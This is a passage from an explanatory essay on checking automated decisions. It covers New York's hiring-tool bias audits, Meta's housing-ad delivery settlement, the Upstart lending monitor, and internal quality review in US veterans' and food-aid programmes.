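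Three quarters of the reports used "historical data", meaning records of real candidates. The law lets an auditor pool such records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. Audits posted by the airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington seemed to include identical results for the same HireVue tools. This is legal, but such an audit can't show a JetBlue applicant how JetBlue treats people like her, because employers often set different cut-off scores for the same tool.

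Another 16% of the reports used "test data", which the law allows when there are too few real records. Practice varied widely. One audit used a random number function to generate the applicants' scores. Random scores are unrelated to an applicant's sex or race, so large groups will come out about equal however biased the tool is. Other test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

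Even with good data, an audit of a tool that gives scores may not measure the disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an online assessment, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 1. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and five women. The women's impact ratio for interviews is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

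In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered those who had. Where an audit gave the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all of them belonged to the group in question, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They consider that assumption unrealistic. When they instead divided these applicants among groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%. The true figure could differ from both estimates, since people who expect discrimination may be less willing to state their race.

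The audits often lacked basic facts too. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but the researchers could not find this date in 86% of the audits. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, so the earlier results disappeared.

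Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish every audit in one place. A register would make audits easier to compare and keep old results available. It would not end null compliance unless employers also had to declare which tools they consider exempt and explain why.

### The charge of audit washing

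Critics call it "audit washing" when an organisation uses a weak audit to make a system look trustworthy. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, that audits without clear standards would reassure the public while leaving harmful systems in place. HireVue's confidential audit and the pymetrics study had attracted similar complaints before New York's law took effect.

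Some of the New York audits nearly fit this description. One, based entirely on test data, had a green, yellow and red dashboard on which every result was green. A supplier wrote that its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version omitted applicant numbers. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards, even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

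But washing does not explain everything in the sample. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, and all of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. An employer interested only in good publicity would probably not have posted them. The tables may be accurate even when the claims made about them are misleading. A regulator could deal with much of the problem by restricting those claims, for example by forbidding an employer to call a tool unbiased because of an audit that used no data from real applicants.

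Intent to mislead is also hard to prove. A small employer may sincerely believe that a legally required "bias audit" shows whether its tool is biased. Journalists made the same mistake in early news reports, telling readers that companies would have to prove their software was free from bias.

### Two readings of the same 32 companies

The city assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly handles matters such as unpaid wages and dishonest sales practices. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the commissioner, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

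In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies in the state, published an examination of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances.

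*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so the firm has a commercial interest in how strictly the city judges those audits. Nobody has established that all 17 were violations. Even so, two public bodies examined the same companies and reached very different totals, and poor access can hardly explain the difference, because the companies had published the audits. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, although both were available to it.

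The department had also taken its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of Gerchick's team work. Outsiders had therefore done the regulator's searching without being asked. But they could only list companies that had published something, so the review missed employers that had posted no audit.

Complaints were unlikely to fill the gap. The department received only two about hiring tools during the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's public hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer it concerned. A better hotline would have a limited effect, because rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them,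 let alone that the employer should have published an audit.

The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the money to do more than respond to complaints. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Among other things, it agreed to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether companies renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It refused to study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the 17 potential violations. These refusals weaken its claim that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, because the rejected steps would have produced some.

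The two sides also seem to have understood the law differently. *Null Compliance* says the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

### New York since the Comptroller's audit

Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026 and soon took a harder line. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery companies over minimum pay. The department also won a judgment of over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the early cases Gibson Dunn describes came under Local Law 144,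 but they show that the department can impose serious penalties when it treats a law as a priority.

The department may turn to hiring tools next. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the department's main interests and advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. The department has more money and staff than before, and a new research and analytics division.

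In May 2026, council member Julie Won introduced a bill that would create an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight inside the department. The office would take complaints through an online portal and recommend enforcement, but it could not impose penalties. If it only waited for complaints, it would face the same obstacle as the hotline, so its value would depend on whether it also searched for employers that had published nothing.

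### Housing advertisements on Facebook

Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to tighter oversight after the US government accused it of discrimination. An advertiser on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, such as all adults in a city. Meta's software then decides which of those people see the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond to it. Ali and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) that this second step can divide an audience by race and sex even if the advertiser doesn't ask for it. They placed several job advertisements with identical eligible audiences. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

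In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing, and announced a settlement at the same time. Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, and to change how it delivers housing advertisements. The department could have ended the settlement and taken Meta to court if it had concluded the changes were inadequate.

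Meta responded by introducing the Variance Reduction System in January 2023. Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, the system compares them with the eligible audience. If one group has seen too little of the advertisement, the system adjusts the bids that Meta's software makes for space on users' screens, so that the group sees more of it. Facebook doesn't ask users for their race, so the system uses estimates based on surnames and where people live.

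"Variance" here means the gap between the makeup of the eligible audience and that of the people who saw the advertisement. If women make up half the eligible audience but receive 62% of the views, the variance for sex is 12 percentage points. The Justice Department and Meta negotiated targets that required Meta, by the end of 2023, to bring the variance for sex down to 10% or less in 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered. For estimated race and ethnicity, Meta had to do the same in 81.0% of them.

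The two parties also agreed on an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, to verify continually whether Meta met the targets. Unlike New York's auditors, Guidehouse had legal backing: Meta had to give it the information it needed, and a federal court could settle disputes about what Meta had to disclose.

Guidehouse's job was to check whether Meta was doing what it had promised in the settlement. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana and colleagues examine whether those commitments were good ones, and identify three ways a platform could meet the settlement's terms without giving people better access to housing.

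One limitation is that the targets count views instead of people. Suppose an advertisement for a flat is open to 1,000 men and 1,000 women. If 600 men see it once each and 100 women see it six times each, both groups have 600 views and the variance is zero, even though six times as many men as women have seen the advertisement.

The terms also allow levelling down. If an advertisement for a flat first reached 800 men and 400 women, Meta could remove the difference by showing it to 300 of each, and 100 fewer women would see it.

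Finally, the targets apply to a share of advertisements, regardless of how many views each one gets. Suppose Meta runs 1,000 housing advertisements, of which 190 get 100,000 views each and 810 get 1,000 views each. Meta would meet the target for race by correcting only the 810 small ones, although 96% of all views would come from the advertisements it had not corrected.

These weaknesses in the terms don't show that Meta exploited them. To see what the system did in practice, Imana and colleagues bought advertisements on the platform like any other customer. They found that the system reduced variance but made it more expensive for advertisers to reach each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers then tested their own simpler method, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost. Fairer delivery therefore didn't require the extra expense,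 which came from Meta's design.

Meta could reply that the government had agreed to the measure, and that a company needs a fixed target to build toward. That is a fair defence of Meta's compliance, but not of the target. An official verifier who holds a company to an agreed number has little reason to ask whether the number was well chosen, and may have no authority to do so. An uninvited researcher is free to ask, but Meta doesn't have to act on her findings.

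Guidehouse's role depended on the settlement, which provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. Imana and colleagues' method requires only an ordinary advertiser's account, so other researchers can repeat it without a settlement as long as Meta will sell them advertisements.

### The monitor at Upstart

Upstart is an American company whose machine-learning model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what price. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, published a small test in which it requested loan offers for invented borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more on a five-year loan of $30,000 than a graduate of New York University.

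A handful of invented borrowers can't show how a lender treats Black applicants in general. But the test attracted attention, and in December 2020 the group, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (a civil rights organisation) and Upstart agreed to appoint Relman Colfax, a law firm known for civil rights work, as an outside monitor. No court had ordered this, and Upstart could have refused. By cooperating, Upstart got an examiner that could study the model itself instead of inferring its behaviour from a few loan offers.

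The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It checked whether any of the model's inputs was a close proxy for race, as a postcode might be in a segregated city, and found none. It then compared outcomes by race, which it had to estimate because American lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race except on mortgages. The model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants.

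Both findings can be true. If Black applicants have lower incomes and less savings on average, a model that uses only ordinary financial information will approve a smaller share of them. An examiner might have cleared Upstart after checking only the inputs, or accused it of using proxies for race after checking only the approval rates.

American regulators had long also asked in such cases whether another model could serve the lender's needs about as well with a smaller gap between groups. Lawyers call such a model a "less discriminatory alternative". The monitor set out to look for one, but Upstart, which updates its models often, replaced the model under examination before the monitor had finished the analysis.

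A company may have good business reasons for such an update, and forcing it to keep using an inferior model for an auditor's convenience would make little sense. It could still preserve a working copy of the old model and let the monitor test the new one before launch. The benefits agency's contract should require the same of its supplier.

The monitorship ended in March 2024 with a disagreement over how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller gap. The monitor argued that because any measurement of a model's accuracy is uncertain, a lender can't be confident that an alternative model is less accurate when the measured difference is within that uncertainty. In that case, the monitor said, the lender should treat the two models as equally good and use the less discriminatory one. Upstart did not accept that it could disregard a loss of accuracy within that range.

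The dispute is hard to settle. Suppose a lender tests two models on 10,000 past loans each. Of the loans the current model would approve, 5.0% end in default. The alternative's rate is 5.2%, but its approval gap is much smaller. With samples of this size, chance alone could easily produce a 0.2-point difference, which is the monitor's argument. But 0.2 points is also the best available estimate of the true difference, and over a million loans it would mean 2,000 more defaults. This supports Upstart's position, because a lender that accepted such a loss at each of five updates could end up a full point worse off without ever having seen a clear difference.

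More data would help with part of the disagreement. Detecting a difference of 0.2 percentage points reliably would take about 190,000 loans for each model, by the sample-size formula for comparing two rates. A large lender might have that many. The two sides could then agree on how many more defaults the alternative would lead to and still disagree on whether to accept them. A civil rights lawyer may accept 2,000 more defaults in exchange for thousands of loans to people whom the current model turns away, while a company that sells accurate predictions to banks may not.

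The agreement gave nobody the power to decide, so the monitor published its view and Upstart remained free to keep its own model. A federal regulator is now less likely to force a decision, because in April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects rather than intentional discrimination.

### Who sets the measure and who settles a dispute

| | Who chose the outsider | Who set the measure | What could follow a disagreement |
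|---|---|---|---|
| New York hiring tools | The employer | The city, though employers decide whether their tools are covered | The employer could hire another auditor, and the public might never hear of the dispute |
| Meta's housing advertisements | The Justice Department and Meta | The same two parties, by negotiation | A court could rule on what Meta had to disclose |
| Upstart's loans | Upstart and two outside organisations | Disputed to the end | The monitor could publish its objections, but Upstart made the decision |

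In each case, the company had some influence over the measure. New York's employers can avoid it by changing how much weight they give a score. Meta helped choose a target that counts views, and Upstart could reject the monitor's test for an acceptable alternative. Some influence is useful because a company knows its own system and can point out a measure that makes no sense. But it also knows which measure it can meet most easily, and may push for that one. A regulator can reduce this risk by asking outside researchers to look for flaws in a proposed measure before anyone signs an agreement. Imana and colleagues didn't need access to Meta's software to make their point about counting views rather than people, so somebody could have made it in 2022.

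The cases also suggest that different kinds of dispute should go to different bodies. A judge can decide whether Meta must hand over a file. Two technical teams can settle whether an alternative model really causes more defaults, if they have data on enough loans. Neither is well placed to decide how many extra defaults are acceptable in exchange for a fairer model, or how many claimants a benefits agency may wrongly accuse for each fraud it finds. If a legislature or regulator doesn't decide this in advance, the organisation that runs the system will. Upstart's monitor at least made the disagreement public. In New York, an employer that rejects its auditor's conclusions can post nothing, and outsiders couldn't tell it from an employer that uses no hiring software.

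## How administrations control their own decisions, and how well it works

Upstart's monitor could publish an objection but could not change a loan decision. Public agencies already have people who can. If an official at the benefits agency wrongly stops a payment, her manager can restore it the same day, and a tribunal can order the agency to pay what it owes. Agencies developed these controls for decisions made by people, but most still apply when software has picked the case.

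### From the rulebook to parliament

Written rules come first, because officials use them to decide what counts as income or a valid excuse, and everyone who later reviews the file checks it against the same text. But a rule that treats everyone alike can be unfair. For example, a rule that stops payments after two unanswered letters also stops them for a claimant who can't reply because they are in hospital.

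| Control | What sets it off | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Routine, or trouble in the team | Correct the decision, retrain or discipline the official |
| Quality reviewers | A sample of files | Report errors, often only to the person who made them |
| Appeal | The claimant | Replace the decision |
| Ombudsman | A complaint | Investigate and recommend, but usually not order |
| Inspector or public auditor | Its own plan, or a tip | Publish findings and press for changes |
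| Court | A lawsuit | Set aside the decision, or the rule behind it |
| Legislature | Hearings, audit reports, letters from voters | Question ministers, change the law or the budget |

How closely supervisors can check decisions depends on the caseload. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) describes one American agency, the EEOC, where supervisors review every appeal decision that staff attorneys draft. The Social Security Administration has to review a sample of decisions instead, because its roughly 1,500 judges disposed of more than 750,000 cases in 2018, or about two per judge per working day.

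### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways a legislature can watch the agencies it has created. In a "police patrol", the legislature examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. With "fire alarms", it gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice a violation, complain and seek a remedy, and it steps in when they complain.

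McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred "fire alarms", where it responds to complaints about agencies, to "police patrols", where it looks for problems itself. They were replying to scholars who had seen few patrols and concluded that Congress neglected oversight. Patrols use up time on conduct that nobody objects to, while alarms direct politicians to what their voters care about, and the people who complain do much of the work. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein later found that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, although he considers Congress badly designed for the job.

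The distinction between patrols and alarms also applies to controls inside an agency, where quality review is a form of patrol and appeals serve as alarms. Alarms work well when the person harmed can recognise the harm and has the means to act. A claimant will notice when her payment stops, but she can't raise an alarm about a difference between groups that her own case doesn't show.

Appeals are also a poor guide to an agency's overall error rate, as Michigan's experience showed. Ho, Marcus and Ray add that people who receive benefits by mistake don't appeal, and that whether an immigrant appeals a flawed order depends partly on whether the government is detaining him. Agencies also don't necessarily learn from the cases they lose. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that its judges' decisions were sent back to them for largely the same reasons from year to year.

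The number of challenges to decisions is also hard to interpret. According to NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes*, pending requests for a second look at veterans' claims have doubled since President Trump took office. This could mean more mistakes, more decisions or slower reviewers. An administration can also ignore warnings, as Australia's did when tribunals ruled against its Robodebt scheme.

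Ho, Marcus and Ray therefore want agencies to check random samples of cases, plus extra cases of the kinds most likely to go wrong. If 1% of the benefits agency's claimants are self-employed, a random sample of 400 files will contain about four of them. Checking another 100 self-employed claimants' files would show whether officials miscalculate irregular incomes. The agency would then have to weight the results so that those 100 files didn't distort its overall error rate.

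### Accuracy in many cases, fairness in one

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw doubted that hearings were the best protection for most claimants. His book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983) examined how the Social Security Administration decided disability claims and set out three ideas of what makes such decisions just.

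Mashaw described three models of a just administrative system. Under "bureaucratic rationality", the system applies the law's policy accurately and consistently at a reasonable cost. Under "professional treatment", it serves each person's needs, as a doctor would. Under "moral judgment", it gives each person a fair hearing and decides what they deserve. Mashaw found all three attractive, but thought that an agency pursuing one would usually have to give up part of the other two.

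Suppose the benefits agency decides 20,000 disability claims a year and gets 10% of them wrong. It can afford either hearings for people who request them, which would correct 400 errors, or better medical evidence in every case, which would cut the error rate to 6% and prevent 800 errors. But with the second option, the 1,200 people whose claims the agency still decides wrongly would get no hearing. Mashaw proposed managing the whole system well, with statistical checks on its decisions, and relying less on courts and hearings.

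Greenberg (1984), reviewing Mashaw's *Bureaucratic Justice*, called the book "a paean to the unleashed bureaucracy". He was a Social Security judge, and Mashaw's proposals would have reduced his role. He wanted to keep hearings and to bind judges to published precedents, and he objected to giving managers more power to write rules without public procedures.

However, Greenberg's own figures support part of Mashaw's diagnosis. Judges granted benefits in more than half the cases they reviewed, and individual judges' rates ranged from 10% to 90%. A claimant's chances evidently depended heavily on which judge heard her case. Greenberg suspected that the high overall rate was politically convenient, because it satisfied the people angry enough to appeal while the rest gave up. If so, the appeals system rewarded persistence as well as correcting errors.

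The Supreme Court moved some way toward Mashaw's position in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Courts now decide how much procedure an agency owes people by weighing the individual's interest, the government's interest and the risk of error under the existing procedure. Ho, Marcus and Ray read this as a test of how accurate the whole system is.

*The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) argues for combining the two approaches. It is about American civil courts, where a bank or landlord with a lawyer typically faces a defendant without one. These defendants have a formal right to be heard but often can't use it. The paper argues that judges should draw out the relevant facts themselves, and that courts should monitor and reduce errors across all their cases. Both would help at the benefits agency, since a statistical check can expose a bad rule for calculating income and a conversation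 can reveal that one claimant was in hospital.

Automation has not made individual treatment less important to people. *In Defence of Mashaw's Administrative Justice Models* suggests that automated decisions may show that people sometimes expect professional treatment and moral judgement even from officials who are neither professionals nor judges. A claimant may want someone to listen to her even if the agency can prove its error rate has fallen.

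### The case for leaving control with the administration

According to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020), accountability requires information about what someone did, an explanation of it, and the possibility of consequences. Outside auditors often struggle to get that information. A manager already has the legal authority to demand the file, question the official who handled it, and reverse the decision.

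An internal reviewer who has handled thousands of housing claims knows that an unanswered letter often means the claimant has moved. An outside statistician might need months to learn this, and might never think to ask. Ho, Marcus and Ray want quality reviewers to have such experience and the respect of their colleagues, but also enough independence to criticise them. They acknowledge that these aims conflict, because insiders know more than outsiders but are less free to object.

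Administrative control can also put things right for one person. A successful appeal can get someone the money for their rent, which publishing an impact ratio can't do. The government also answers to voters for the result, unlike an audit firm. Parliament can question the minister about how many honest people the agency may investigate for each fraud it finds, and voters can remove the government if they dislike the answer.

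These are strong reasons to leave decisions to the administration, but they aren't evidence that its internal checks find and correct many errors.

### Reviewing decisions on veterans' benefits

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute a decision on their benefits. Those who lose can go to a federal court, which may remand the case, sending it back to the Board for another decision. For many years, the Board had a team of full-time attorneys check some of its judges' draft opinions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the decision became final.

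The Board chose 5–10% of drafts for this review at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed drafts were alike on average. If the review removed errors that mattered, the court should have sent back fewer of the reviewed cases. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared almost 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and found that the review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. The estimates were precise because there were so many cases.

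The Board's internal records pointed to a reason. The programme meant to correct errors also produced the Board's official accuracy rate, so each error the reviewers recorded made the Board look worse. Ho and colleagues conclude that the review was probably ineffective by design. Ames and colleagues (2020), in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, go further and argue that the Board used it to placate Congress with "the appearance of accuracy".

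If judges wrote every draft more carefully because reviewers might pick it, reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved equally, and the study could not have detected the benefit. But the later record gives little sign of a large benefit of this kind. The Board reported 94% accuracy for 2018, a year when its output rose by 62% (Ho and Marcus, 2019, *When the VA Misrepresents Performance, Veterans Suffer*). A director at GAO told Congress that the court had sent back about 80% of the Board decisions appealed to it over three years, often because the Board had explained its findings inadequately (Curda, 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*).

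The two percentages measure different things, since veterans choose which decisions to appeal, while the accuracy rate covers a random sample. The standards also differ, because the Board's reviewers count only errors they consider "undebatable", and both a majority of the team and its chief must agree on each one. Poor explanations are the most common reason decisions fail in court, but they are usually debatable errors, so a decision could pass the review and still fail in court.

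By 2023 the team was sampling about 300 drafts a month, out of some 100,000 decisions a year. That is enough to calculate a fairly precise accuracy rate, but Curda reported that the Board had no written procedure for doing so and had lost data. As a result, GAO could not verify the rates for two of four years. Judges could also decide for themselves whether to correct an error. The Board generally agreed with three of GAO's four recommendations but rejected the fourth, which was to study whether its judges decide consistently.

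The office that makes the first decision on veterans' claims had a similar gap. *The Office of Field Operations Did Not Adequately Oversee Quality Assurance Program* (2021), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general, found that quality reviewers routinely identified errors and passed them on, but managers didn't ensure that regional staff corrected them adequately.

### Checking food-aid payments

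The American food-assistance programme SNAP has a more demanding form of quality control. Each state rechecks the income, rent and family size of a random sample of households that receive benefits. Federal reviewers then recheck part of that sample. If they find more errors than the state did, the federal government adjusts the state's error rate upward.

The payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so they don't cancel out. Suppose a sample of households received $200,000, with some overpaid by a total of $14,000 and others underpaid by a total of $4,000. The error rate is $18,000 ÷ $200,000, or 9%. Most errors are mistakes by staff or households, not fraud.

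Two levels of review did not keep the reported error rates accurate. In 2015 the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that states had been treating cases with errors differently from the rest. Some used consultants or special committees to re-examine only the cases where a reviewer had found a mistake, and to look for ways to reduce the error or drop the case. Federal reviewers, who relied heavily on the states' own files, had missed this. States had a clear motive, since they could win bonuses for low error rates and face penalties for high ones.

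The department then found problems with the data in most states and published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The published rate rose from 3.66% for 2014 to 6.30% for 2017. Nobody knows how much of that increase came from more honest counting. Wisconsin and Virginia each paid the federal government about $7 million in 2017 to settle claims over their figures. By the 2024 fiscal year, the national rate was 10.93%, with 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments.

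The federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits, but a 2025 law will require most states with an error rate of 6% or more to pay a share from October 2027.

| State's payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state whose residents receive $2 billion in benefits would pay $200 million at an error rate of 9.9% and $300 million at 10.1%. A sample of about 1,000 households can't reliably distinguish the two rates. Whether the state owes the extra $100 million therefore depends partly on chance, which gives it a much stronger reason to argue with its reviewers about each doubtful case.

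The payment error rate also excludes wrongful refusals and terminations, which federal rules count separately. A state could lower its rate by demanding more payslips and interviews, which would make payments to the remaining households more accurate, while eligible families who couldn't complete the paperwork went without food aid.

SNAP's system still provides better evidence of accuracy than the Board's, because a second government repeats some of the work. Its history suggests that the second reviewer needs to collect evidence independently, as the colleges did when they repeated auditors' measurements in Gujarat. It took an inspector general from outside the routine process to discover that federal reviewers were not doing enough of this.

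### A person who checks the software

Governments have usually extended administrative control to software by requiring a person to review its output. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion to depart from the output. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", but none defines the word precisely.

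An agency can escape the first kind of rule by having an official click "approve". The other two work only if people can tell when software is wrong, and Green finds that most evidence suggests they can't. People often defer to automated advice even when other information contradicts it. Training reduces this tendency, known as automation bias, but doesn't eliminate it. When people do override an algorithm, they tend to do so in the wrong cases.

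Police in London who used live facial recognition deferred to it too much, thinking its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, regularly depart from the risk scores they receive, often to detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing. Several studies found that judges were harsher toward Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Telling officials to trust software less would not solve both problems, because judges already override it too often.

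Wrong suggestions from software can mislead experts too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Explanations don't reliably help. In some of the studies Green reviews, an explanation made people trust the software more even when it was wrong.

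Checking a system's output is difficult partly because an agency buys a fraud score expecting the software to predict fraud better than its officials can, and then asks those same officials to spot the software's mistakes. An official may also fear the consequences of overriding a score that later proves right. The EDPS therefore recommends that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

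Green's second objection is that a rule requiring human review can make an unreliable system look safe enough to buy, and leave the most junior person responsible when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the officers' poor investigation. The investigation was poor, but the officers' superiors had chosen a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time.

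### Green's alternative

Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. The agency would first have to show that the use crosses no "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could make most of the decisions if they need little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

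Under Green's proposal, an agency that claims its staff will catch errors would also need evidence. It would test the software first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who would use it, and monitor the officials' overrides after launch. The agency would publish its justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. For federal agencies, he suggests the existing procedure for new regulations, which requires public notice and a response to comments.

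Green calls this "institutional oversight". It puts responsibility on the people who choose the system and requires evidence while the software is still fairly easy to reject. But a city council may lack the skill to judge a validation study, and its approval, like Canada's peer review, would not cover later updates.

The proposal also sets a higher standard for new software than for the human process it would replace. This caution makes sense where a faulty algorithm could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. But disability judges whose approval rates ranged from 10% to 90% would not have passed such a test either. An agency that keeps a poor human process while it waits for proof also makes wrong decisions, so the test should compare the software with the human process.

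### When reviewers add something

Some evidence is more favourable to human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child neglect see a score that predicts whether a child will later be removed from home. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that when a technical fault made some scores wrong, staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. Green accepts that staff overrode many errors. Staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

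Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to take advice on it.

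Green himself thinks some improvement is possible. In experiments, people used algorithmic advice better when they had to make a judgement before seeing it. The benefits agency could require officials to read the file and record their view before the score appears. This would take longer, and an official with two minutes per file would probably record a guess.

Working conditions can also lead a caseworker to let a recommendation stand even though she knows another choice would be better. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) assumes that a caseworker can override only a limited number of times. Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make, and half of all cases would benefit from an override, by an average of ten weeks of stable housing. Saving the override for the second case is worth five weeks on average, so she should use it on the first only if that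 family would gain at least five weeks.

The researchers compared this model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of assignments more often when places in scarce housing had just become free, on Mondays, and early in the financial year. The data is only descriptive. The researchers inferred the usual pattern from past assignments, so the caseworkers were not necessarily overriding software. Staffing and the timing of new cases could explain some of the results, but a family's chance of an exception still seems to have depended partly on when it arrived.

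An agency can check its officials' overrides by having a sample of the cases decided again, but it needs a baseline to compare the result with. If 60 of every 100 claims with a high fraud score are fraudulent, an official who dismisses these claims at random will be right 40% of the time. If the agency's officials do no better than that, the agency has to give them more time or information, or stop counting their review as a safeguard.

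## Outside oversight and administrative control compared

Arguments about automated decisions often confuse two comparisons. The first is between software and people as deciders, such as whether claimants would fare better if officials, rather than a score, chose the 5,000 files. The second is between outsiders and insiders as checkers, such as whether an outside auditor would catch more mistakes than the agency's own reviewers. Either outsiders or insiders can check decisions, whether software or people make them.

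| | An insider checks | An outsider checks |
|---|---|---|
| People decide | The Board of Veterans' Appeals reviews its judges' drafts | Federal reviewers recheck a state's food-aid decisions |
| Software decides or recommends | Britain's DWP analyses the fairness of its own fraud model | The Netherlands Court of Audit inspects government algorithms |

A fair comparison should vary either who makes the decisions or who checks them, but not both at once. The Board's quality review did not appreciably change how many cases the court sent back. That is a reason to doubt this kind of internal checking, but not to replace the judges with software. Six of nine Dutch algorithms failed the Court of Audit's requirements, but nobody tested the work of human officials against the same requirements.

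Ombudsmen, tribunals and courts are part of administrative control even though the agency doesn't employ them. They mostly handle individual complaints, while an auditor, regulator or researcher usually examines a whole system.

### Faults, speed, cost, remedy and power

| Question | Outside oversight | Administrative control |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults can it find? | Patterns across many cases, a badly chosen target, unlawful inputs | Mistakes in one file, facts that the records leave out |
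| How fast is it? | Often months or years, less with permanent access | A day for a supervisor, much longer for an appeal or a court |
| What does it cost? | A fee for each audit, however many people the system affects | A cost for each case, much of it already in the budget |
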